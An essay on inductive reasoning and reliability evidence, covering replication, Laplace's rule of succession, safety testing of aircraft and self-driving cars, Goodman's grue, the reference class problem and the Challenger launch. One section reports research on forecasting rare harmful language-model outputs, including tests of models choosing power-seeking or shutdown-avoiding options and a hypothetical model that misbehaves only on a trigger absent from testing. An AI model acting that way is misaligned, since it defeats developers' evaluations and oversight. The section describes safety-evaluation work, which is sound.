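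Experiments on cold fusion gave mixed results, although it is supposed to be the opposite case. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had fused atoms of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, inside a palladium electrode at ordinary temperatures. Their evidence was an unexplained release of heat. The official US review that rejected their claim listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not, which is hardly grounds for dismissing an effect of such potential value.

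The reviewers relied more on nuclear physics. Fusion on the scale Fleischmann and Pons claimed should have produced about a billion times more neutrons than they reported, enough to kill everyone in the room. The deuterium atoms were also more than twice as far apart in the palladium as in deuterium gas molecules. Supporters of cold fusion looked at much the same record, including a list of successful experiments that fills nearly ten pages of a 2007 book, and concluded that the physics was incomplete. Both sides said they valued replication, but they disagreed about the background facts.

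Dayton Miller carefully repeated Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment on Mount Wilson and measured an ether wind of about 10 kilometres per second. Popper used this as an example of a stray result. It failed to replicate Michelson's negative result but did not overturn it. Miller was president of the American Physical Society at the time, so physicists could not dismiss him as a crank. But the wind's direction should have swung round the compass every day as the Earth turned, and about 95% of his readings pointed north-west. Einstein suspected small temperature differences in the apparatus, and in 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues linked Miller's positive readings to them.

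Norton's last case is a set of controlled trials in which strangers prayed for hospital patients. In trials in 1988 and 1999, the patients who received prayers did better. Many sceptics, some of them religious, gave these results no weight because they saw no reason to expect divine intervention to show up in recovery statistics. This is Norton's weakest example of successful replication, because a survey in 2000 found that only those two of five trials were positive, so a sceptic could have dismissed prayer on that record alone.

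In 2001, Leonard Leibovici reported a trial in which prayers were said for a random half of a group of patients who had left hospital at least four years earlier. The patients prayed for had had shorter fevers and hospital stays than the others. He later admitted that the article was a spoof with a serious purpose. He argued that if an effect is almost impossible to begin with, even a methodologically correct trial will barely change its probability, so nobody should run one.

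Norton explains all four cases by distinguishing how an effect would appear if it were real from what else could produce the same result. In a drug trial, researchers need to know that the drug could affect the disease and that only one group received it. They also need to rule out other explanations, so they assign patients at random and hide who got the drug. Repeating the trial can reveal some of those other explanations, but it does not test whether the effect is possible or whether this kind of experiment would show it.

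### Replication as a way of finding background facts

Belew (2025), in *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, accepts that replication is not a rule of logic but thinks Norton underrates it. Background facts can support an inference only if they are true, and Belew argues that scientists find out which ones are true by repeating experiments and keeping the facts that hold up. Even a mismatch between results can be useful. Disabling a gene by mutation sometimes gives a different result from interfering only with the RNA copied from it. In some cases this was because the mutant animals had compensated for the disabled gene as they developed, which repeating either method alone would not have revealed.

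Belew also argues that replication can count as evidence when nobody knows how an effect works. Doctors have prescribed metformin for diabetes since the 1950s because repeated trials show that it lowers blood sugar, although researchers still don't know its precise molecular target. Belew's point is true but doesn't quite contradict Norton, who requires only that a treatment could possibly work. An active drug meets that condition even if its mechanism is unknown. Norton thinks homeopathic remedies don't meet it, because they contain no active ingredient. Belew disagrees with him about homeopathy, arguing that scientists would have to take an effect seriously if rigorous trials kept finding it.

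Belew and Norton also read Miller's case differently. Belew considers Einstein's suspicion about temperature a guess until Shankland's group repeated the experiment and reproduced Miller's effect by varying the temperature. Norton describes the group's work as a re-analysis of Miller's existing results, and the paper's title, "New Analysis of the Interferometer Observations of Dayton C. Miller", supports him. If Norton is right, a study of a suspected disturbance in old data settled the matter without any new repetition.

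Belew's general point still holds. Curie could rely on one sample of radium chloride because mineralogists had examined a great many other crystals. Her inference did rest on repeated observations, but almost none of them involved radium.

### What the background facts rest on

An obvious objection is that Norton seems only to have moved Hume's problem. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by generalising from the elements they had tested. By his own theory, they needed other background facts to do so, and those facts needed support in turn.

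Norton replies that the problem is much worse for people who believe in a universal rule of induction. To escape Hume's circle, they have to justify the first rule with a second, the second with a third, and so on. Such arguments soon have nothing to do with what scientists do. On the material theory, tracing an inference back leads to ordinary facts, each supported by ordinary evidence. Norton admits he does not know where these chains of evidence end. They may stop at facts of experience that need no further support, or they may run in a circle. He claims only that nobody has shown the ending to be harmful.

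This does not answer Hume, who could ask how anyone with no background facts would get started. But that doubt applies to the sunrise as much as to any machine. Engineers can examine the links closer to their own machine, and those links differ from one prediction to the next.

Suppose a pressure vessel has a safety plug of pure bismuth, which should melt and release the pressure at 271 °C. The plug can melt only once, so engineers can't test it before installing it. But measurements on three other pieces of pure bismuth are good evidence, because all four pieces are the same element. If the plug were an unidentified wax, measurements on a thousand other waxes would give only a range of possible melting points. A single measurement on wax from the same well-mixed block would be better evidence than all of them. For a one-off system, the number of repetitions matters less than whether engineers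 know of a fact that connects the repeated cases to the new one.

The number of cases examined matters when a prediction relies on cases varying at random. If some plugs from a factory have hidden cracks, engineers must examine many plugs to learn how common the cracks are. But the rate they find applies to the plug in the vessel only if that plug came from the same production process.

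## How much a run of successes says about the next case

Suppose engineers test 1,000 safety plugs from one production process, and every plug melts at the right temperature. The probability that the next plug will work depends on both these results and what the engineers believed about the plugs before the first test. Those earlier beliefs matter more for predictions further ahead, such as whether the next 1,000 plugs will all work.

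### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known answer in the late eighteenth century. He assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, and that before any trials, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally probable. Statisticians call the second assumption a *uniform prior*. A *prior* is someone's distribution of belief before they see the evidence.

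His result follows from a simple picture. Drop a pin at random on a ruler, and let its position stand for the unknown chance of success. Then drop more pins, and count a success whenever one lands to the left of the first. If the first pin is 70% of the way along, each later pin has a 70% chance of being a success. A run of n successes means that the first pin lies further right than all n others. Each of the n + 1 pins is equally likely to be the one furthest right, so the probability of such a run is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability of n + m successes in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next m trials all succeed, given that the first n did:

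(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Laplace's *rule of succession* is the case m = 1, which gives (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three successes it gives 4/5, the figure that came earlier from treating every possible number of successes in four tests as equally probable. For the 1,000 plugs, the formula gives these results:

| Further plugs | Chance that all of them work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
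| 10,000 | 0.09 |
| All future plugs | 0 |

So with the same record, the next plug looks almost certain to work, but there are only even odds that every plug will work in a second run as long as the first. For any finite record, the chance that all future plugs will work is zero, because the formula shrinks towards zero as m grows.

The zero comes from the uniform prior, which spreads belief over infinitely many values and so leaves none for the single value "never fails". If a second engineer starts with a 1% belief that the plugs never fail and spreads the other 99% evenly, that 1% grows to 91% after 1,000 successes. The first engineer is then certain that some future plug will fail, while the second thinks it improbable, even though both are at least 99.9% confident that the next plug will work.

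Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise. He was right to add this, because the same formula gives only a 50% chance that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years.

The rule is least reliable when the record is short. It gives a reactor that has never been switched on a 1/2 chance of surviving its first trial, whether the trial lasts a day or a decade. After one safe year, the chance of a second safe year is 2/3 if we count in years, but almost exactly 1/2 if we count in days. With so little evidence, the answer depends mostly on the assumption that all values for the chance of success per trial are equally probable, and that assumption means something different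 when the unit of time changes.

### Exchangeability

Laplace's calculation treats the next plug as one more draw from the same source. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found a way to state this assumption without mentioning an unknown chance. A person considers cases *exchangeable* if they think a set of results is equally probable in any order. If three tests include one failure, for example, that person thinks the failure was equally likely to come first, second or third.

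De Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who holds this view of an endless series of successes and failures must reason as if the series had a fixed but unknown chance of success, p, with each trial independent of the others once p is given. The probability they assign to any particular sequence of s successes and f failures is

∫ pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dF(p),

where F describes how they spread their belief over the possible values of p. Laplace's rule is the result of choosing a uniform F.

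Exchangeability allows past cases to count equally, but how much they count depends on the prior F, which the theorem leaves open. For example, someone who gives every possible sequence the same probability, as in the no-free-lunch calculation, also treats the cases as exchangeable. Their F puts all its weight on p = 1/2, so they learn nothing about the next case from any record.

The order of successes and failures often matters. A parachute wears out, so it is more likely to fail on its last jumps than on its first. Programmers repair software when it fails, so its failures tend to come early. An engineer who applies the plugs' success rate to one more plug is claiming to know of nothing that sets that plug apart from the others.

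### What a clean record rules out

Many engineers prefer not to state a prior, and they can instead use a bound from classical statistics. If a system fails with probability q on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. That chance falls to 5% when qn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n successes and no failures, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

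For the 1,000 plugs, the bound is 3 in 1,000, which is weaker than you might expect from a perfect record. If one plug in 400 were bad, a batch of 1,000 would still have an 8% chance of having no failures.

The word "confidence" has a special meaning here. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. That is a different claim from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Suppose that of every 100 designs submitted for testing, 99 fail exactly at the limit and one is perfect. About five of the 99 will pass by luck, along with the perfect one, so most of the designs that pass will be bad. (With a uniform prior, the two kinds of confidence happen to require almost exactly the same number of trials.)

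### Requirements too strict to test

The 3/n bound is useful for plugs because engineers can melt 1,000 of them. It is much less useful for an aircraft. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, US and European regulators require catastrophic failures in civil aviation to be so improbable that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. That means a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need some 340,000 years and a thousand aircraft would need more than three centuries, and the engineers could not change the design in the meantime.

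In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter. They worked out how long a test would last, on average, before a system that just met the target failed once:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
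|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

A possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs, and the logarithms of the probabilities lay roughly on a straight line. If the line continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

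Speeding up the tests helps when a system rarely receives inputs in service. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, testers who can run each input in a tenth of a second could reach the target in 16 days. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so its testers can save almost no time this way.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published the same general conclusion in 1993 and called such requirements "ultra-high". A system could be much worse than required and still pass any feasible test. They also argued that confidence in a system over a much longer period than the one observed has to come mostly from what people believed beforehand. The rule of succession shows why, since a clean record alone supports only about even odds of another clean run of the same length.

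The problem is milder for road vehicles. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the classical method to calculate that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show that they match this rate. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths over that distance on average, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a car ten times safer would cause at least one about a quarter of the time.

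Regulators respond to untestable requirements in different ways. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities accept evidence that developers followed high-quality practices and do not require statistical evidence about design faults in software. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single layer has to meet an ultra-high requirement alone.

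### Conservative Bayesian inference

If developers have good reasons to trust a system before testing it, they may need fewer tests. A full Bayesian calculation requires an assessor to state how probable every possible failure rate is, and hardly anyone can defend such a detailed opinion. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the few prior beliefs they can defend, then calculates the worst conclusion compatible with those beliefs.

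Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the target of matching human drivers. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a vehicle is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. This leaves open exactly how safe the vehicle is, whether the belief is true or false. In the worst case, it is either exactly a hundred times safer than a human driver or only just worse than one. A vehicle that only just misses the target is the hardest unsafe vehicle to detect by driving it.

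Let p be the human death rate per mile and ε the rate a hundred times lower. After n miles without a death, the odds that the vehicle meets the target are at least

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n(p − ε)).

The second factor is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That means multiplying the odds by only 19/9, or about 2.1, and 69 million miles of driving are enough to do it. The same formula gives the distance for other starting odds.

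| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical answer of 275 million miles is close to what an assessor would need after starting out 50% confident in the claim. An assessor who starts at 90% needs about 200 million fewer miles. That reduction comes from the initial belief, so it is justified only if that belief is.

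Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for the belief. An assessor could find what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults, then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data. Simulated driving without failures could strengthen the belief. They find high confidence most plausible where a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, does not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

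But a record of similar vehicles would be very hard to get for this belief. The developers of one earlier vehicle would have needed about 27.5 billion miles without a death to show by driving alone that it was a hundred times safer than a human driver. Most of the 90% would therefore have to come from reasoning about the design, and that reasoning may contain mistakes. Bishop and colleagues give two examples of expensive, carefully checked systems that went into service with serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

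Small details of a prior can also matter more than they seem to. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have a 99% chance of working on all of its next 46 *demands*, the occasions when it is called on to work. With a uniform prior on the *failure probability per demand*, the chance that the software fails on any one demand, 4,602 successes are enough, as the extended rule of succession confirms. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those three probabilities, the software needs 46,861 successes. An assessor who picked the uniform prior for convenience would therefore skip nine-tenths of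 that testing because of assumptions that nobody had checked.

All these calculations assume that trials are independent once the failure rate is fixed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor suspects that successes and failures come in runs. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises for a while and then falls.

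More successes can reduce confidence because a very long clean record can be better evidence that something is wrong with the tests than that the system is good. In the worst case, the good system fails once in 100,000 demands on average. If its trials are independent, the chance of a million successes in a row is about 1 in 22,000. A worse system could easily produce the same run if its results were strongly correlated, for instance because the tests were all easy in the same way. Salako and Zhao also mention faulty checking, which could let failures go unnoticed. If the assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no faults at all, confidence no longer declines, because a perfect system would also produce an endless run of successes. But it still levels off short of certainty, as it did with the faulty instrument that every laboratory shared.

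### Staged deployment

Developers who cannot prove that a system will be safe for its whole life can start with a more modest claim, run a few copies for a short time, and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how far ahead developers can claim safety after each period of safe operation.

In the simplest version, an assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults and will therefore never cause an accident of that kind. The worst case is a faulty design with an intermediate failure rate. If the rate were high, an accident would probably have happened already, and if it were very low, the next period would probably be safe anyway. An assessor who starts out 92% confident that there are no faults, and wants 95% confidence that the next period will be free of accidents, can extend that period to about five times the length of safe operation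 so far. In the worst case, a faulty design would have had a 69% chance of surviving the past period but only a 16% chance of surviving the next one.

With a test fleet of constant size, two safe months therefore support a claim about the remaining ten months of the year. For vehicles with a planned life of 30 years, five safe years support a claim about the other 25. A growing fleet gets through the same fivefold extension in vehicle-months sooner. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the extension lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the safe period. One safe year then supports a claim about roughly the next year and a half.

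One of the paper's numerical examples shows how sharply expansion can shorten the period a claim covers. Five pilot vehicles run safely for 24 months, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. That record supports a claim about the next 600 vehicle-months, which the same five vehicles would take ten years to complete. If the factory then starts to add ten vehicles a month, the claim covers only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15.4 months. The developers can choose a rate of growth that leaves them time to learn from each stage.

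How far each stage can extend depends on the initial confidence. For 95% confidence in the next period, the requirements are:

| Next period as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence needed that there are no faults |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

The method is practical for small extensions of the record because the assessor needs little initial confidence. To reach 95% confidence about a period 100 times longer than the record, the assessor must start with nearly 95%, as Littlewood and Strigini's argument implies.

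Bishop and colleagues' method applies only if the vehicles and their use stay the same, or if the developers show that changes have not made the vehicles less safe. A belief in zero faults is plausible for a simple machine in a mine or factory but not for a complex car on public roads, although the method can cover such a car's early trials approximately. A single accident removes all the confidence the calculation supports.

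The method also can't justify the first run, because the length of the claim it supports is a multiple of past operation, which is zero at that point. The decision to run the system at all has to rest on other evidence. This is tolerable when the first stage puts only a few vehicles at risk, because an accident would do limited harm and the developers could learn from it. A probe that lands once can't start with a smaller stage. The method is also little help if the first failure could be as bad at a small scale as at a large one.

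### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, routinely have to predict far beyond their test records. They may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to answer billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent after release. If developers sample answers and see no failures, the 3/n bound applies, so they would have to check three billion answers to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion.

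A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, therefore measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. Two queries that both got a refusal may differ enormously in elicitation probability, and the highest probabilities show how close the model is to failing.

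The team converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the sample. They fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. *Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

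Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase will halve it again, so the worst of 10,000 queries will have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. Developers who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no harmful answers.

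In the main experiments, the researchers used one model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared each forecast with the measured value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic had developed them from. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

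Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings for this task. Some of the others missed by much more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries rather than to the worst ones. Underestimates matter most because they make developers think a model is safer than it is.

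The team also tested whether models would choose options that increased their own power, avoided shutdown or copied important information elsewhere. They asked multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions that gave the model a particular job. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in more open situations.

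Other researchers have since developed more efficient ways to estimate very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs whose probability lies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling would take too many samples. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of one in a billion, and researchers can estimate each step from a modest sample. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use signals from inside the model to identify partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and sample more continuations of those. Researchers can easily copy a partly written answer and continue it a thousand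 times, which aircraft testers can't do with a flight.

The Anthropic study made forecasts for at most several thousand times as many queries as it sampled, while a deployed model may answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think their trend line would hold at that scale, but they could not check it. They also drew the test sample and the later queries from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt to the model.

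Their method relies on near misses as well, since it can forecast a failure that nobody has seen only because some queries in the sample already come closer to it than others. Suppose a model behaved badly only in response to a signal that no query in the sample contained. The measured probabilities could then all be tiny and show no upward trend, and the forecast would be reassuring however many queries the developers had tested.

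## Choosing which past cases count as the same kind

People have to decide what to count before they can count past cases. The engineers with 1,000 safety plugs had already decided that the plugs were all of one kind and that melting at the right temperature was the result that mattered. In the schema from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every A observed so far has been B, so the next A will be B. Anyone using this schema has to choose both A, the class of cases, and B, the property to predict in the next case. People who choose differently can make opposite predictions from the same observations.

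### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on the choice of property. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he picked some future time t and used it to define "grue", the word that Norton later turned against general rules of induction. In substance, the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) is:

x is grue if and only if someone examines x before t and x is green, or nobody examines x before t and x is blue.

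An object does not have to change colour to be grue. An emerald examined before t is grue because it is green, and it stays green afterwards, while an emerald first examined after t is grue only if it was blue all along.

Suppose jewellers have examined 1,000 emeralds, all of them green, and t is midnight tonight. All 1,000 are also grue. The rule of succession gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the first new emerald examined tomorrow will be green. It gives the same probability that the emerald will be grue, which for that emerald means blue. These probabilities can't both be right, since they add up to almost 2. Examining more emeralds tonight would not help, because each green one would also be grue. Anyone can define similar words with red or yellow in place of blue, so the same 1,000 emeralds seem to support any colour.

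Ordinary words can also cause trouble, as "wax" did for melting points. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but one third son in a room is not evidence that all the men there are third sons. Goodman called claims like the one about copper *lawlike*. Lawlike claims also support conclusions about what would happen if things were different. If this spoon were copper, it would conduct electricity, but even if every man in the room were a third son, another man would not become one by walking in.

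### Attempts to rule out grue

One natural complaint is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time, while "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that induction should use only properties whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Goodman answered with another word, "bleen", for things that someone examines before t and that are blue, or that nobody examines before t and that are green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our words in terms of theirs:

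x is green if and only if someone examines x before t and x is grue, or nobody examines x before t and x is bleen.

To them, "green" is the word that mentions a time. We can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but that is a fact about human eyes and doesn't prove that emeralds follow the distinctions human eyes can make.

A preference for simple hypotheses has the same problem if "simple" means having a short definition, because "green" has a short definition in English but a long one in the other language. Computer scientists sometimes measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce the data, but that length depends on the programming language, and somebody could build "grue" into one. The choice of language matters less as observations from after t come in, but by then the prediction is no longer needed.

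Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. On his account, we may project a hypothesis if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases left to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden by one with better-entrenched terms. Howard Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, offers counterexamples to this account. Even if the account describes our habits correctly, it doesn't help much with a new kind of machine, because people may have relied on the entrenched words only in conditions where they happened to work. If two conflicting hypotheses both use well-entrenched words, Goodman's theory doesn't let us project either.

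Quine's appeal to natural kinds seems right for emeralds, and Norton's objection to it matters little where scientists have good theories of which kinds are natural. Quine's appeal is less useful for machines. Two pieces of bismuth have the same melting point because of what bismuth is, but two flights of one spacecraft may have only the design in common, and no law of nature ensures that the design will work the same way both times.

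In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed a test that does apply to machines. The emeralds in the jewellers' sample would still have been green if nobody had examined them before t, but they would not have been grue. They are grue only because they were examined before t, which won't be true of tomorrow's emerald, so they give no reason to expect that emerald to be grue. For a machine, we can ask whether its past trials would still have succeeded under the conditions of the next one. Answering that requires background facts about the machine, as we would expect from Norton's theory.

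### The reference class problem

The choice of class is as open as the choice of property. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the English logician John Venn observed that everything has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. In his example, nine out of ten Englishmen who live in Madeira are worse off for it, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) who live there are better off. The two figures support opposite advice for John Smith, an Englishman with consumption who is deciding whether to go. If consumptive Englishmen make up no more than a tenth of the Englishmen there and no more than a tenth of the consumptives, the figures are compatible with Madeira helping all of them or none of them.

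Reichenbach gave the *reference class problem* its usual formulation. To find the probability of a single event, we must first put it in a class, and different classes lead to different probabilities. He recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". A life insurer who knows that a customer is 50 and smokes should use the death rate of 50-year-old smokers, not the rate for everyone aged 50. But the rule doesn't help with John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, if nobody has kept statistics on consumptive Englishmen. It also leaves open how many cases are needed for statistics to be reliable.

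Each detail we add to the description of the new case leaves fewer past cases that match, though those that remain are more like it. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so a record of 24 trials can cover at most 24 of them. If we keep adding details, the class eventually contains only the new case. That class is a perfect match, but it has no record before the trial, and afterward its success rate of 0% or 100% only restates the outcome.

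Philosophers used to treat this as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every interpretation of probability that can guide decisions:

- On the classical interpretation, probability is the share of equally possible cases, so we have to choose how to divide up the possibilities. In the no-free-lunch example, one division gave a fourth success a probability of 1/2 and another gave it 4/5.
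- On the logical interpretation, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim. It changes with the evidence we include and, in Carnap's version, with the language we state it in, so "grue" comes back.
- On the propensity interpretation, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. We have to decide which features belong to the set-up.
- On the subjective interpretation, probability is a person's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, no class is needed, but then a person may believe almost anything about the next trial. If beliefs also have to match known frequencies, the person must choose which frequencies.

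Hájek calls the versions that escape the problem "no-theory theories", because they leave it obscure why anyone should act on the probabilities. He suggests treating conditional probability as basic. An event then has a probability only given some description, so nobody needs to ask which class yields the true one. He concedes that this doesn't tell someone making a decision which description to use. Using everything known about the case usually doesn't help, because the description then fits only that case. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling probabilities degrees of belief doesn't remove the difficulty of working out what objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

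The problem is less serious for people who make many predictions at once. An insurer who expects 2% of a group of customers to file claims can check the figure at the end of the year and divide the group differently if it was wrong. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for large sets of predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. When a system gets only one trial, there is only an individual case to predict.

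### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986), the shuttle had flown 24 successful missions in the previous 57 months. If all shuttle flights count as the same kind of case, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 26 chance that the flight after those 24 would fail.

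The cause was a leak in the right-hand of the two solid-fuel rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit lower than at any earlier launch, according to the commission's findings, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Inspectors had found heat damage or soot at the seals after four of the 21 earlier launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and after all three colder ones.

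Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, describes another record, a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights. Of these, 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Many were early flights that exposed design errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle has two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure is roughly double the rate for a single rocket.

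| Class | Record before the launch | Estimated chance of losing the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights | 24, none lost | 1 in 26 |
| Shuttle flights with seal damage | 7, none lost | 1 in 9 |
| Shuttle launches below 61°F | 3, none lost | 1 in 5 |
| Shuttle launches at 36°F or below | no launches | 1 in 2 |
| All solid-fuel rockets | nearly 2,900, with 121 failures | 1 in 12 |
| Mature solid-fuel rockets | 1 failure in 50, on Feynman's estimate | 1 in 25 |

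The first four estimates come from the rule of succession, and they don't show that cold weather was dangerous. No shuttle had been lost in any of those classes. The estimate rises from 1 in 26 to 1 in 5 only because the classes get smaller, and the rule moves towards 1 in 2 as the number of cases approaches zero. Three safe launches in the rain would also have given 1 in 5. The class "flights with seal damage" is also a problem because nobody could know before a launch whether that flight would belong to it.

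The evidence that cold was dangerous comes from counting launches with damaged seals instead of lost shuttles. Seals were damaged on all three of the coldest launches and on four of the 21 warmer ones. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, the chance that all three of the coldest launches would be among the seven with damage would have been 35 in 2,024, or less than 2%.

Even this pattern appears only if we count the flights without damage. The Presidential Commission printed one plot of the damaged flights alone and another of all the flights. Four of the seven damaged flights had launched in the warmer weather, so someone who looked only at those seven could think temperature made no difference. But the 17 flights without damage had all launched at 61°F or above.

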